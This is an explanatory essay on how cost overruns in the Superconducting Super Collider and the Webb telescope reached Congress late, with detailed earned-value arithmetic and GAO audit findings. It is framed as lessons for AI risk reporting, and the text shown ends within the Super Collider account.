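# Late discovery of trouble in big science projects: the Super Collider, the Webb telescope and lessons for reporting AI risk

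## How a funder learns what a science project will cost

The Superconducting Super Collider and the James Webb Space Telescope were two very large US government science projects. In both cases, Congress grasped the likely cost years after someone between the builders and Congress had a figure close to it. Congress cancelled the collider in 1993. The telescope continued after an independent review in 2010 and launched in December 2021. In both projects, some people sent warnings that others misread, overruled or did not examine, so simple concealment does not explain either case. Governments now similarly depend on frontier AI developers, the companies and laboratories that train the most capable general AI models, to tell them about trouble with those models.

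### The two projects

The Super Collider was to be the world's largest particle accelerator, built to study the basic constituents of matter. About 10,000 superconducting magnets would steer and focus two beams of protons in opposite directions through a 54-mile tunnel south of Dallas, and the beams would collide inside large detectors. The Department of Energy ran the project. In January 1989 it hired Universities Research Association, a nonprofit association of 79 research universities, to design and build the laboratory, and the association hired industrial firms for the magnets, tunnels and buildings. *Super Collider Is Over Budget and Behind Schedule* (1993), an audit by the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), reports that in January 1991 the department estimated the cost at $8.25 billion. The department expected $2.6 billion of that to come from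 outside the federal government, chiefly from foreign countries and the state of Texas.

Webb is NASA's successor to the Hubble Space Telescope. It has a mirror 6.5 meters across, works 1.5 million kilometers from Earth at temperatures colder than liquid nitrogen, and looks for the first galaxies. Goddard Space Flight Center, a NASA field center in Maryland, managed the project and did much of the instrument work itself. The prime contractor, Northrop Grumman, held a contract worth nearly half the project's budget. Congress funded NASA's work through annual appropriations. By fiscal year 2010, Webb took about 40% of the agency's astrophysics budget, according to the *James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) Independent Comprehensive Review Panel (ICRP) Final Report* (2010).

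### The reporting chain

The legislature funds a big science project through a chain of offices, and the same offices report back on its condition. The chains for the Super Collider and the Webb telescope were similar.

| Level | Super Collider | Webb | What people at this level see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | Universities Research Association and its subcontractors | Northrop Grumman and its subcontractors | The cost of each task, technical problems as they arise |
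| Project office | Energy Department's project office in Dallas | Project office at Goddard | Contractors' performance reports, regular meetings, lists of problems that have no budget yet |
| Agency headquarters | Department of Energy | Astrophysics Division, Science Mission Directorate, NASA's senior managers | Periodic status reports, the project's budget proposal |
| Budget office | Office of Management and Budget | Office of Management and Budget | The agency's budget request |
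| Legislature | Congress | Congress | The President's request, testimony, yearly reports |

Cost reports lose detail at each step on the way up. Contractors collect actual costs in control accounts, each covering one piece of work and assigned to one named manager. GAO's *EVM Process* explains that the reports sent upward usually summarize those accounts. The project office also gets less detail about the distant future, because the forecasts described in GAO's *Contract Performance Reports* usually cover the next six months in detail and later periods in larger blocks.

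Headquarters may receive many reports and still learn little from them. The JWST Independent Comprehensive Review Panel found "over reporting and under reviewing" on the Webb project. The project sent monthly and quarterly reports to successive levels of Goddard, the science directorate and the agency, but none of those offices had analysts whose job was to test the figures.

Congress is furthest removed from the work. A statute requires major NASA programs to report each year on changes to their committed cost and schedule. But in a case study of a later NASA project, the Space Launch System rocket, GAO pointed out that this report covers overruns that have already happened, so legislators cannot use it to act before the money is spent. The rocket's contractors also measured their progress against an internal launch date 11 months earlier than the one NASA had promised, so even a careful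 reader of their data could not easily tell how the project was doing against NASA's date.

### What the cost terms mean

A project's baseline is the approved cost, schedule and scope against which managers measure its progress. NASA sets it at the Confirmation Review, the decision that commits the agency to a cost and a launch date. Life cycle cost is the total from first design through operation. The two can differ considerably, and headline figures for different projects are often not comparable. Webb's life cycle cost included about $0.6 billion for five years of operations. The Super Collider's $8.25 billion was a construction baseline that left out about $500 million for detectors and $400 million for work before operations began, which the Energy Department hoped to fund from other sources. Leotta (2019) reports in *GAO Updated New and Coming Best Practice Guides* that in recent audits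 program offices typically did not include all life cycle costs in their estimates.

Reserve, also called contingency, is money in the budget that managers hold for problems instead of assigning it to planned work. The Super Collider had two such funds. The Energy Department's contingency could pay for additions to the project's scope, while Universities Research Association kept a separate management reserve for overruns. The timing of a reserve matters as much as its size, because a project cannot meet this year's problem with money that Congress will appropriate in three years. Goddard's rule was therefore a reserve of at least 25% in every year.

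A project holds reserve to cover threats and liens. A threat is a known problem that may cost money or time but has no budget yet. Once managers judge that it is certain to happen, it becomes a lien, a claim on the reserve. Northrop Grumman valued a threat by multiplying its cost by its likelihood, so a part with a 30% chance of failing a test, where failure would cost $10 million, would count as a $3 million threat. Goddard's managers did not use that method. Two lists of the same problems could therefore have different totals, and a reader higher up would need to know which method was used.

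The confidence level is the estimated probability that a project will finish at or below its budget. NASA's policy was generally to budget at 70%, which leaves a 30% chance of an overrun even if the estimate is sound. The percentage comes from a model, so it will be too high if the project team leaves known threats out of the inputs.

For that reason agencies also seek an independent cost estimate, made by people who do not answer to the project. GAO's *The Four Characteristics of a Reliable Cost Estimate and their Best Practices* includes reconciling the project's own estimate with an independent one in what makes an estimate "credible". To reconcile the two, the project has to find out why the figures differ, not simply choose the lower one.

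### Earned value

A funder can tell little about how a project is doing from spending alone. A team that has spent less than planned may have done the work for less money, or it may have done less work. The funder can distinguish these cases by comparing spending with earned value, which is the budgeted cost of the work completed. GAO explained the idea in its Super Collider audit using an imaginary stretch of tunnel.

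The plan is to dig 10,000 feet in a month for $10 million. At the end of the month the crew has dug 7,000 feet and spent $8 million. The crew has finished 70% of the work, so the earned value is 70% of $10 million, or $7 million. Two subtractions give the tunnel's condition:

- Schedule shortfall: $10 million planned − $7 million earned = $3 million of work not done.
- Cost overrun: $8 million spent − $7 million earned = $1 million.

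The tunnel is late and over cost, but an official who saw only the spending, $8 million against a planned $10 million, might conclude that it was $2 million under budget.

The cost performance index expresses the overrun as a rate. GAO's *Analyze Performance* defines it as earned value divided by actual cost, which here is 7 ÷ 8 = 0.875. Each dollar spent has bought 87.5 cents' worth of planned work. An index below 1 means the work is over budget.

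A forecast of the final cost has two parts, the money already spent and the cost of what remains. The remaining 3,000 feet have a budget of $3 million. If the crew carries on at the same efficiency, they will cost 3 ÷ 0.875, or about $3.43 million, and the whole tunnel will cost about $11.43 million. There is a shorter route to the same answer. Money spent so far equals earned value divided by the index, and the cost of the remaining work equals its budget divided by the index. Added together, they give:

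Projected final cost = total budget ÷ cost performance index = $10 million ÷ 0.875 ≈ $11.43 million.

This assumes that lateness adds no further cost. A more pessimistic version divides the remaining work by the product of the cost index and a schedule index, which is earned value divided by planned value (here 0.7). That gives about $12.9 million for the tunnel. GAO's *Project Future Performance* notes that the combined index usually produces the highest forecast.

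A funder can use the same arithmetic to test a contractor's promise. To finish for the original $10 million, the crew would have to do $3 million worth of digging with the $2 million left, or $1.50 of work for every dollar. So far it has done 87.5 cents of work for every dollar. GAO gives a rule of thumb that a forecast is too optimistic if it requires an efficiency more than five percentage points above the efficiency to date.

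A cost overrun shrinks only if later work comes in under budget, which GAO calls highly unlikely. A schedule shortfall, by contrast, disappears by completion because all the planned work is then done. How soon the cost index gives a dependable forecast is less settled, so an early index is better evidence that a project is in trouble than of how much the trouble will cost. An article in *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #108* cites a 1996 study by Christensen in which forecasts from the index settled within 10% of final cost at about the halfway point, and work from 2019 that puts the point for earned value forecasts at about 70% complete.

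Earned value can also miss problems. Tunneling can be measured in feet, but management work has no physical product and earns value as time passes. GAO advises a closer look when such work makes up more than 15% of a budget. Managers can assign too much of the budget to early tasks, which makes the first years look healthy and leaves too little for the last ones. They can keep changing the baseline to match what they have spent, which is called a rubber baseline. The calculation leaves out threats until someone adds them to the plan. NASA also did not require its centers to use earned value on work they managed themselves, so its requirement did not cover a large part of Webb.

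### Who checks the figures

Contractors and project offices produce nearly all of these numbers. Outsiders can check them in four ways, which differ in who appoints the checkers and who is told the results.

NASA convenes a standing review board for a project and calls on it at major milestones such as the Confirmation Review. The board advises the Agency Program Management Council, the senior officials who make the decision. Webb's board had a chair from outside the government, and only the chair could make its recommendations. The board had no responsibility for the money.

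An independent estimating office is a permanent staff of cost analysts. NASA's was the Independent Program Assessment Office, based at Langley Research Center and overseen by a headquarters office for program and cost evaluation. Its analysts were NASA employees who did not report to the Webb project. But they prepared their estimate to support the standing board, which was free to decide whether and how to use it.

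*GAO Agile Assessment Guide* (Leotta, 2024) describes GAO, the legislature's auditor, as an independent, nonpartisan agency that serves Congress. The President appoints its head, the comptroller general, for a 15-year term with the Senate's consent. GAO's Super Collider audit began with a letter of May 1992 from two members of a House subcommittee, Howard Wolpe and Sherwood Boehlert, and GAO delivered the results to the leaders of the full committee in February 1993. Nine months is not slow for an audit of that size, but a project that spends more than $1 million a day will spend a lot before the results arrive.

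A special panel is convened after the trouble is plain. Senator Barbara Mikulski, whose subcommittee handled NASA's funding, requested the Webb panel in a letter. NASA's associate administrator convened it in 2010 to answer her letter, and it reported to NASA.

The auditor is the only one of the four that works for Congress. A standing board or an estimating office may get the cost right, but legislators will not learn of it unless the agency decides to tell them.

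### Reporting lag

Reporting lag is the time between when a warning first appears inside the reporting chain and when the funder receives it in usable form. A warning can reach the funder without being usable. A legislator who sees a red mark on a status chart knows that something is wrong with the cost, but not whether the project needs another $50 million or another $1.5 billion, and she would vote differently in those two cases.

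Sometimes the delay arises because nobody measured the cost. The Super Collider's prime contractor, for instance, still had no fully working cost and schedule control system in early 1993, four years into its contract. This kind of delay fits the definition awkwardly, because the lag is counted from the first warning, and there is no warning until someone works out the cost. A short measured lag can therefore make a project with poor cost records look better than it was.

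In other cases someone has the figure and does not pass it on, though not necessarily to hide it. Northrop Grumman and Goddard both kept lists of threats to Webb, but the project did not budget for a threat until it had gone through a formal process. The project also did not communicate the lists clearly to the science directorate in Washington.

A warning may also reach people who do not act on it, because they misread it, prefer another estimate or have no money to offer. If those people are at agency headquarters, the lag continues, since the funder still does not know. If Congress has the warning in usable form and does nothing, the lag is over, and whether to pay is a political choice. Better measurement would help in the first of these situations, but not when headquarters already has the number and has set it aside.

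## How the Super Collider's price was set, 1983 to January 1991

### From $4 billion to $5.9 billion

In July 1983 the High Energy Physics Advisory Panel, a group of scientists who advise the Energy Department, recommended that the United States immediately start building a very large proton collider. The department and the directors of the national accelerator laboratories then commissioned a design study from about 150 physicists and engineers. By April 1984 the group had worked out three approaches and judged them all feasible. The estimated cost that year was $4 billion, according to GAO's *Federal Research* (1991), a chronology of the project's cost figures.

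A design group based at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory issued a full conceptual design in March 1986. President Reagan endorsed the project in January 1987, and the department gave Congress a price of $5.3 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *Costly Super Collider Angers Panel* (1991) puts the 1987 price at $4.4 billion, the figure before inflation. The department gave Congress a price of $5.9 billion in 1989, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Summary Audit Report on Lessons Learned from the Superconducting Super Collider Project* (1996), an internal review done after the cancellation. GAO's chronology lists $5.1 billion for that year. GAO warned that the figures were not strictly comparable, because some left out costs and others covered different periods.

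Before construction began, Congress received a higher estimate from its own Congressional Budget Office. *Risks and Benefits of Building the SSC* (1988), which the office published in October of that year, estimated that construction alone would cost $6.4 billion, based on how the costs of the department's earlier accelerators had grown. The project's own estimate was between $3.9 billion and $4.8 billion for construction and pre-operating costs together. The budget office's figure was therefore at least a third higher, even though it covered less. The report also gave Congress alternatives, such as deferring the decision or joining CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, in building its Large Hadron Collider.

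### A different machine

The $5.9 billion price was for the 1986 design. While Congress was debating whether the country could afford the collider, the project's physicists were recommending major changes to the design. Universities Research Association opened the new laboratory near Dallas in March 1989, and the laboratory's staff spent the next year adapting the design to the Texas site and to newer findings about superconducting magnets. They kept the original goal of two beams with an energy of 20 trillion electron volts (TeV) each. In June 1990, a review committee of the DOE Office of Energy Research, the part of the department responsible for the project, compared the old and new designs.

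| Feature | 1986 design | 1990 design |
|---|---|---|
| Energy of protons entering the main ring | 1 TeV | 2 TeV |
| Circumference of the high energy booster | 6.0 km | 10.9 km |
| Circumference of the main ring | 82.9 km | 87.1 km |
| Magnet aperture (inner diameter of the coil) | 40 mm | 50 mm |

Protons would gain energy in a chain of four smaller accelerators, the last of which was the high energy booster, before entering the main ring. A beam needs the most room inside the magnets just after it enters the ring, when its energy is lowest and flaws in the magnetic field disturb it most. Recent data had shown that lingering currents in the superconducting wire distorted the field, and that the distortion changed over time. Protons delivered at 2 TeV instead of 1 TeV would be much less sensitive to these flaws, but the booster would have to be nearly twice as long.

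The wider aperture improved the quality of the field and made the collider more likely to run reliably. The designers also moved the focusing magnets closer together, from 114 meters apart to 90. That change, together with space for alternative beam routes around the detectors, lengthened the main ring from about 52 miles to 54.

The committee found the new design technically sound, so the laboratory had good reasons for the changes. They were expensive, though, because they affected the magnets, the largest item in the budget. The main ring's superconducting magnets accounted for $1.9 billion of the laboratory's 1990 estimate, and the committee described that part as a considerable extrapolation from past experience. The department had changed the magnet design in December 1989. A second GAO report titled *Federal Research*, issued in April 1991, found that the department had not yet built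 or tested a full-size dipole (the type of magnet that bends the beam) to the new design.

Congress had some notice that the price would rise. According to the American Institute of Physics's *Looking Back* (1993), *The Washington Post* reported on its front page late in 1989 that technical problems could add 30% to the cost. That would have brought the total to about $7.7 billion. The Department of Energy wrote in its *FY 1991 Congressional Budget Request* that it was revising the design, cost and schedule and would submit new figures once it had validated them.

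### Three reviews in 1990

The laboratory's new estimate was $6.57 billion in 1990 dollars. Expected inflation up to the time of spending raised it to $7.8 billion, and money already spent in 1988 and 1989 to $7.97 billion. The department arranged three reviews of this estimate for the summer of 1990.

The Office of Energy Research committee spent six days at the laboratory, where its specialists questioned about 160 staff members and compared the plans with existing accelerators in the United States and Europe. It raised the basic cost by only 1%. Its main objection was to the contingency, which it raised by 53%, from 13% of the basic cost to 20%. Most of that increase was for the magnets, and the new total was $8.4 billion. The committee added that the laboratory's figure "probably represents a lower bound", because it depended on rapid hiring, a fast research program and funding of more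 than $1.25 billion a year from 1992 to 1995.

A subpanel of the High Energy Physics Advisory Panel (HEPAP) made the second review. In its report, HEPAP recommended planning for about $8.6 billion, adding 6 to 12 months to the schedule, and spending another $300 million so that the collider could open with two large detectors.

The third estimate, $11.8 billion, came from the department's independent cost estimating staff, who used outside contractors and worked separately from the office in charge of the collider. They disagreed with the laboratory about the cost of magnets and detectors, contingency, inflation, and the likely cost of delays. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General, they considered the laboratory's estimates unrealistic and unachievable.

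| Source of the figure | Estimate | Compared with the $8.25 billion baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, with earlier spending | $7.97 billion | 3% lower |
| Office of Energy Research committee | $8.4 billion | 2% higher |
| HEPAP subpanel | $8.6 billion | 4% higher |
| Independent cost estimating staff | $11.8 billion | 43% higher |

In January 1991 the department set the baseline at $8.25 billion. The independent estimate was $3.55 billion, or 43%, higher. GAO's chronology describes the baseline as "reconciled" from the estimates of various groups in the department, but the baseline was lower than the estimates from all three reviews.

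The January 1991 baseline also had a smaller contingency, which GAO lists as $843 million. The laboratory had asked for $920 million, and the Office of Energy Research committee had recommended $1.4 billion. All three figures are in year-of-expenditure dollars. The new plan put the peak years of spending between 1994 and 1997, later than in the laboratory's plan. This would normally add inflation, but the total was still below the committee's.

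The department had some reason to prefer the lower estimates. Two groups with detailed knowledge of accelerators had come within $200 million of each other, and one of them had checked the estimate part by part and found the basic cost credible. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The subpanel belonged to the same advisory body that had recommended the collider in 1983, and the committee's chairman worked for the office that sponsored the project. The group with the fewest ties to the project gave by far the highest estimate. Members of the subpanel and of the independent estimating team also took part in the committee's review, so the three groups had heard much of the same evidence.

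### What Congress knew of the $11.8 billion

The official report to Congress put the collider's cost at $8.2 billion. It reached lawmakers around the beginning of February 1991 and attributed the increase largely to design changes that scientists considered necessary, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cost of Super Collider Climbs*. The Inspector General's auditors do not mention any higher figure in the department's submission.

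The independent estimate was known outside the department, however. *The SSC takes on a life of its own* (1990), published in *Science* on August 17, discussed the estimating group's work five months before the department fixed the baseline. Members of Congress knew the amount by May 9, 1991, when a House subcommittee questioned department officials for five hours, partly about the $11.8 billion. The department dismissed the figure as misleading. The Los Angeles Times reported that officials cited "a variety of arcane accounting practices" and left several members unsatisfied. Sherwood Boehlert, the subcommittee's senior Republican, accused the department of "outright lies" and said he no longer saw how the project could go ahead.

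The independent review took place in late June or early July 1990, so members of Congress had the number within about ten months. By the stricter definition of reporting lag, the delay was longer. The members had two totals $3.55 billion apart and the department's statement that the higher one was misleading, but no item-by-item reconciliation to show how much of the difference came from accounting. On June 30, 1993, GAO, Congress's own auditor, testified in *Federal Research* (1993) that construction would cost more than $11 billion.

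### The $1.2 billion outside the estimate

Accounting did explain part of the difference. GAO identified about $1.2 billion of known costs that the department had left out of the baseline.

| Cost left out | Amount | Expected source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the cost of the detectors | $500 million | Mainly non-federal contributors |
| Laboratory work before operations began | $400 million | The department's High Energy Physics Program |
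| The department's own program direction | $118 million | Outside the construction appropriation |
| Infrastructure and general support | $125 million | Texas |
| Land | $60 million | Texas |

The department had long left certain costs out of its accelerator prices, and its own policy once allowed this. An official who managed only the construction appropriation could defend the practice because it kept that account separate from the laboratory's running costs, but it made the total harder for Congress to see. Pre-operations work and program direction came to $518 million, which the federal government would have to pay however the costs were classified. If outside contributors did not pay for the detectors, Congress would have to provide that money too or accept less capable instruments.

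GAO had already made this complaint in April 1986, before the collider reached Congress as a formal proposal, in a report called *Information on DOE Accelerators Should Be Better Disclosed in the Budget*. In June 1990, the DOE Office of Energy Research committee also noted that the laboratory's total left out about $350 million for running the parts of the machine that would be finished first and for general laboratory services. It found these costs reasonable and wrote that the laboratory needed money for them. GAO later concluded that the laboratory and the department had obscured the full cost, and the department changed the practice.

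The omitted costs explain only part of the difference between the two estimates. Even if the independent staff had counted every item in the table, those items would raise the baseline by only $1.2 billion, to $9.45 billion. The remaining gap of about $2.35 billion, two-thirds of the total, would come from disagreement about the cost of the work itself.

### The foreign contributions

The baseline also depended on money nobody had promised. When the estimate was $5.9 billion, the Office of Management and Budget expected $1.8 billion of it to come from non-federal sources, with Texas and foreign countries each providing about $900 million. By January 1991 the non-federal share had risen to $2.6 billion. Texas's contribution to the baseline was almost unchanged at $875 million, but the foreign share had grown to $1.7 billion. The department had therefore assigned about a third of the $2.35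 billion increase in the project's price to foreign governments.

American officials tried to raise money abroad. In 1988 the Secretary of Energy formally invited his counterparts in the six other major industrial democracies to take part, and senior delegations later visited Europe, Japan and South Korea. Some of the amounts they hoped for were unrealistic. The $25 million they expected from Canada was more than that country's annual budget for high energy physics. A French official said his government would have had to triple its research budget to contribute anything. The chairman of Britain's science research council said Britain had made no commitment, and that if it had the $15 million the Americans expected, it would spend it on the planned European accelerator.

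Japan was the main hope for foreign money and might contribute up to $1 billion. But the Japanese government wanted firm support from Congress before it committed, and many members of Congress wanted foreign money before they gave that support. When no other country came forward, support in Congress weakened and Japan put off its decision.

The department understood at least part of this before it set the baseline. In the fall of 1990 its officials conceded in a document sent to the White House that the United States might have to carry most of the construction cost for several years. Congress learned of the document when Boehlert and the subcommittee's chairman, Howard Wolpe, released it at the May 1991 hearing. The only foreign pledge at that point was $50 million from India. GAO reported that by early 1993 the department was confident of only about $400 million by 1999, which left a shortfall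 of $1.3 billion. The Inspector General's auditors found that none of the seven countries the project had asked for support gave any cash.

Department officials later argued that insisting on commitments first would have been unrealistic, because it would have given foreign governments a veto over an American project, and those governments were unlikely to commit money before Congress did. This is a reasonable argument for starting without signed agreements, but it does not justify counting $1.7 billion as expected income when Congress had approved the project on the understanding that others would pay about a third.

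### Was the high estimate right?

Nobody can check the $11.8 billion against a final cost, because Congress stopped the project in October 1993. The best available test is the breakdown of cost growth in the Inspector General's report, which starts from $5.9 billion and has four parts:

- $2.3 billion came from design changes, including the larger accelerator, the wider magnets and more ambitious detectors.
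- $1.2 billion was for the known costs that the department had left out.
- $1.5 billion was for further risks that could materialize if nobody managed them.
- $2 billion came from stretched funding, as first Congress and then the executive branch spread the money over more years.

Together these add $7 billion and bring the total to $12.9 billion, near the top of the unofficial range of $11 billion to $13 billion at the end of the project. The independent estimate was about 9% below that total, and the official baseline was 36% below it.

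That comparison may make the independent estimators look better than they were, because the last two parts were not certain in 1990. Adding the parts one at a time is a fairer test.

| Costs included | Total | Official $8.25 billion | Independent $11.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design changes and omitted costs | $9.4 billion | $1.15 billion too low | $2.4 billion too high |
| Further risks as well | $10.9 billion | $2.65 billion too low | $0.9 billion too high |
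| Stretched funding as well | $12.9 billion | $4.65 billion too low | $1.1 billion too low |

The baseline is too low in every row. It is closer than the independent estimate only in the first row, where none of the further risks occur and all the money arrives on time. The independent estimate would have been too high for a project that went that smoothly, but it was a much better guide to the project the department was actually running. The $1.2 billion and $1.5 billion figures came from a review committee that the department set up in 1993, so they do not depend on the judgment of hostile outsiders.

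In its formal reply to the Inspector General, the department blamed much of the real increase on Congress and later the executive branch, which had spread the funding over a longer period and so forced the schedule to slip. Its officials agreed that the project should have had a working cost and schedule control system early on, but said it would not have prevented the major increases.

The evidence partly supports them, because a cost system in Texas could not have prevented federal decisions that raised the project's expected cost. Congress had appropriated $182 million less than the department requested for fiscal years 1992 and 1993, and the department estimated that each year of delay cost about $400 million. AIP cites a GAO estimate that the Clinton administration's 1993 decision to slow the project would add at least $1.6 billion.

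But stretched funding accounts for $2 billion of the $7 billion, or 29%. The January 1991 baseline, set before the cuts of 1992 and 1993, already included the $2.3 billion for design changes. The department also knew about the other costs when it left them out. The effect of slower funding was foreseeable too. The Office of Energy Research committee had warned in 1990 that the total was likely to rise significantly if the project fell behind schedule or got its money late.

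## The Super Collider under construction and its cancellation, 1991 to 1993

From January 1991 the Energy Department had an official price for the collider but no reliable way to measure progress against it. Contractors designed buildings, dug tunnels and developed magnets for more than two years while nobody in the department could say what the finished machine would probably cost. The House of Representatives voted to stop the project in June 1992, eight months before Congress's auditors published a cost forecast based on the work done by then.

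### A small project office with a direct line to the Secretary

In March 1990 contractors had about 500 employees in Texas, but the department had permanently assigned only seven people there, one from its collider office and six support staff from its Chicago Operations Office. The DOE Office of Inspector General found that the jobs of headquarters program manager, project manager and division chief in Texas were vacant. The department named a project manager that May, but some key jobs were still open in April 1991, when GAO reported high turnover at the laboratory and the department's program office. Headquarters was also short of staff and relied almost completely on Universities Research Association for key decisions.

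In late 1989 the laboratory told the Department of Energy that its new design would add more than $2 billion to the price. After that, James Watkins, the admiral who was Secretary of Energy, wanted tighter control. Michael Riordan, Lillian Hoddeson and Adrienne Kolb tell the story in *Tunnel Visions* (2015), a history of the project. According to Riordan's article *A bridge too far* (2016), adapted partly from that book, Watkins had Edward Siskin inserted into the laboratory's management in late 1990 to wrest control from the physicists. In an account of a later physics conference, Riordan adds that Watkins sent to Texas two trusted colleagues from the nuclear navy who reported directly to him.

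A physics project normally reported to one of the department's operations offices and to the Office of Energy Research at headquarters, and both reviewed it. Officials feared that headquarters could not act quickly enough on such a large project, so the collider's project director reported straight to the Secretary. This let bad news reach the Secretary more directly, but it bypassed the people who would have checked the figures. The department later conceded that the Office of Energy Research had not carried out its standard reviews, and that problems the usual process would have corrected had grown worse.

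The project office and the Chicago office had divided the accounting work in a memorandum, but neither periodically reviewed the contractor's finances. Chicago believed these reviews were not its job because the memorandum did not mention them. The project office did not do them because the department's rules assigned them to a chief financial officer. The department did not routinely review the contractor's systems until 1993.

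Riordan thinks the project director's direct line to the Secretary most likely both helped and hurt the project. It was of limited use for cost reporting, because the director could report only what he knew, and the laboratory had not yet built the system he needed to track costs.

Universities Research Association also had little capacity to check its own work. Until 1992 its audit manager was its only internal auditor. He reported to the head of the legal department, although the Department of Energy's independence standards required him to report to the head or deputy head of the organization. In 1992, three years into the contract, the association added staff and moved the auditor under the laboratory director.

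### Four years without a working control system

The association's contract of January 1989 required it to set up a Cost and Schedule Control System as soon as possible. Such a system compares spending with earned value and forecasts the final cost. But GAO found that until March 1992 the association's monthly reports listed only what it had spent, not the budget or the earned value.

The association's managers had given the system low priority and few staff. One reason was that they were still revising the work breakdown structure, the document that divides a project into tasks, and would have had to redo any schedule based on the old version. That would justify a delay of some months, but the association did not begin training its managers to use the system until May 1992. Riordan also points to a difference in working habits. The Defense Department required these systems on its large projects,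 so engineers from military contractors expected one, while high-energy physicists were used to running their projects without one. The two groups clashed particularly over the lack of a system.

A preliminary schedule in May 1992 showed that in one year of the mid-1990s the project would need over a quarter more money than planned. Officials expected lower spending in later years to make up the difference. The schedule still lacked detailed plans for the large detectors, so nobody could fully coordinate the detectors with the halls that would house them.

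In January 1993 the association delivered its first complete cost report to the department, but warned that the numbers were inaccurate and should not be used for analysis. Much of the inaccuracy came from the accelerator and magnet divisions charging some of their work to project management. Project management therefore appeared to be 35% over budget in fiscal year 1990 and 89% over in 1991, while accelerators and magnets looked cheaper than they were. The association's cost manager knew of the errors but had not corrected them, because the association had not decided how to reallocate the money.

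The department's analyst needed six months of accurate data to produce a meaningful forecast, so GAO estimated that the forecast could be ready no earlier than July 1993, four and a half years after the contract. Riordan credits Siskin and John Rees, who became project manager in 1992, with finally getting a computerized system running and the project under better control. The system was running by June 1993, but GAO testified that month that its data were still too inaccurate to rely on.

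Department officials said they had other ways of following the work. They read monthly progress reports and met the contractor's managers as often as once a week, which the project director considered adequate. But the participants kept few or no minutes, so GAO could not check what they had learned. The officials also neglected to analyze existing cost reports. The main construction and magnet subcontractors had working reporting systems, but the department did not agree to start reviewing their reports monthly until November 1992. This is harder to excuse than the missing central system, because the reports already contained much of the bad news.

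### How the records hid overruns

The official baseline set aside no money for the association's management reserve, its fund for overruns. The association was supposed to fill the reserve with savings from other parts of the project. On October 1, 1992, the account showed a balance of $2.1 million, but the previous July the department had approved $22 million of additional tunneling work to be paid for from the reserve. The official who kept the account had the information he needed to record the charge, but he had still not done so by October 23. With that charge included, the reserve had a deficit of $19.9 million.

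In May 1993 the association acknowledged that the reserve's deficit had grown to $53 million, counting changes it had not yet posted. GAO found another $22 million in approved changes and recording errors, which brought the deficit to $75 million. Because the reserve was empty, GAO treated the deficit as an undisclosed claim on the department's contingency. The laboratory's managers maintained that the $53 million represented only potential increases, which future savings might offset, but that defense does not apply to changes the department had already approved.

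Slow bookkeeping could explain the missing $22 million, but it less convincingly explains some of the practices that the DOE Office of Inspector General found. The construction subcontractor altered its baseline reports retroactively. One month the reports showed construction $47.6 million over budget, and a month later the altered versions showed no overrun or delay. The laboratory also charged some building alterations to its technical services accounts instead of its construction accounts, which made construction look cheaper. Two connector roads were finished or under construction before anyone approved the formal changes to build them. The auditors did not establish a motive for any of this in their summary.

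The association kept a larger sum out of the baseline for 21 months. In July 1991 it hired General Dynamics to lead development of the main ring's bending magnets and Westinghouse to learn the design from General Dynamics, so that the two could later compete for the production contract. Together these awards exceeded the magnet baseline by about $117 million. The association did not add the excess because it expected competition to save as much during production. It began formally recognizing the extra cost in April 1993, after its own studies had cast doubt on the savings. GAO argued that the association should have recorded the known cost at once and listed the hoped-for saving separately.

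The first five tunnel contracts came in a net $31 million below their combined baseline of $146 million, and the association projected savings of $58 million on all ten. But additional work on tunnel shafts would cost $22 million and additional cooling systems $34 million, leaving about $2 million of the projected savings. The department and the laboratory mentioned potential savings in testimony to Congress and in public statements. The laboratory's division managers, however, were reluctant to report savings officially because they feared the project's managers would cut their budgets.

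The department also defined overruns narrowly. GAO counted an overrun whenever a task cost more than its baseline budget, but the department did not recognize one until the cumulative cost of the work exceeded its cumulative baseline, including contingency. The department's method let lower costs on some tasks offset higher costs on others, but it also meant that the project could use up its contingency without officially having an overrun.

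If costs rose further, the department planned to remove or postpone parts of the machine, a policy it called "build-to-cost". The two large detectors would cost about $1.1 billion, but the baseline included only $596 million for them. The project director suggested postponing one until the accelerator was running. Physicists objected that they needed two detectors to confirm each other's discoveries, and that adding the second later could shut the collider for up to two years. Under this policy, officials could truthfully promise to stay within $8.25 billion, but Congress would get less for the money.

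### Projecting the cost of construction

GAO asked the department to analyze the subcontractors' reports. The most important covered Parsons Brinckerhoff/Morrison Knudsen, the firm that designed the tunnels and buildings and managed their construction. By August 1992 it had spent $141 million and was $47 million over budget. Its contract work had a baseline of $1.25 billion, so the arithmetic runs as follows:

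- Earned value: $141 million − $47 million = $94 million.
- Cost performance index: $94 million ÷ $141 million ≈ 0.67.
- Projected final cost: $1.25 billion ÷ 0.67 ≈ $1.88 billion.

That projection, the lowest of the department's, is about $630 million, or half, over the baseline. Construction was 19% behind schedule, and a forecast that combines the cost and schedule indexes would come to about $2.3 billion. Trends on the magnet development contracts also pointed to overruns, of about a quarter for General Dynamics and 37% for Babcock & Wilcox, which was developing the focusing magnets.

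The department replied that it was too early to extrapolate because each subcontractor had spent less than 20% of its budget, the reports left out some contract changes, and heavy spending on start-up and engineering in the magnet contracts would not necessarily continue. GAO agreed that later data would be more reliable, but pointed out that Babcock & Wilcox had already spent 21% of its budget, which was above the department's own 20% threshold.

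Research on the index supports the department's caution. Christensen found that forecasts stabilize at the halfway point, and the construction firm had spent only about 11% of its budget. There was also reason to doubt that the firm's early record would continue, because through fiscal year 1991 its design and engineering services had cost over 50% more than planned, while the first five tunnel contracts had come in about 21% below their baseline.

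The $1.88 billion figure was therefore not a dependable prediction. But the same figures show what would have to happen for the department's price to prove accurate.

| Planned work completed for each further dollar | Final cost | Overrun |
|---|---|---|
| $1.04 | $1.25 billion | None |
| $1.00 | $1.30 billion | $47 million |
| $0.85 | $1.50 billion | $251 million |
| $0.67, the rate so far | $1.88 billion | $625 million |

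To finish within the baseline, the firm would have had to raise its efficiency from 67 cents of work per dollar to $1.04, far more than the five-cent improvement that GAO's rule of thumb allows. Department officials said that contract changes made in November 1992 would keep the increase below $60 million, which still required about 99 cents per dollar. At the department's request, the association prepared a second set of projections, in which all the contracts came in on budget. Those projections assumed no further cost increases, so they were not evidence that the baseline would hold.

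Waiting until the halfway point for a dependable index would have meant spending more than $4 billion of the estimated $8.25 billion. Congress had to vote on the project's funding every year, so a rough warning at 11% was more useful to it than an accurate forecast at 50%, as long as legislators knew how rough the warning was.

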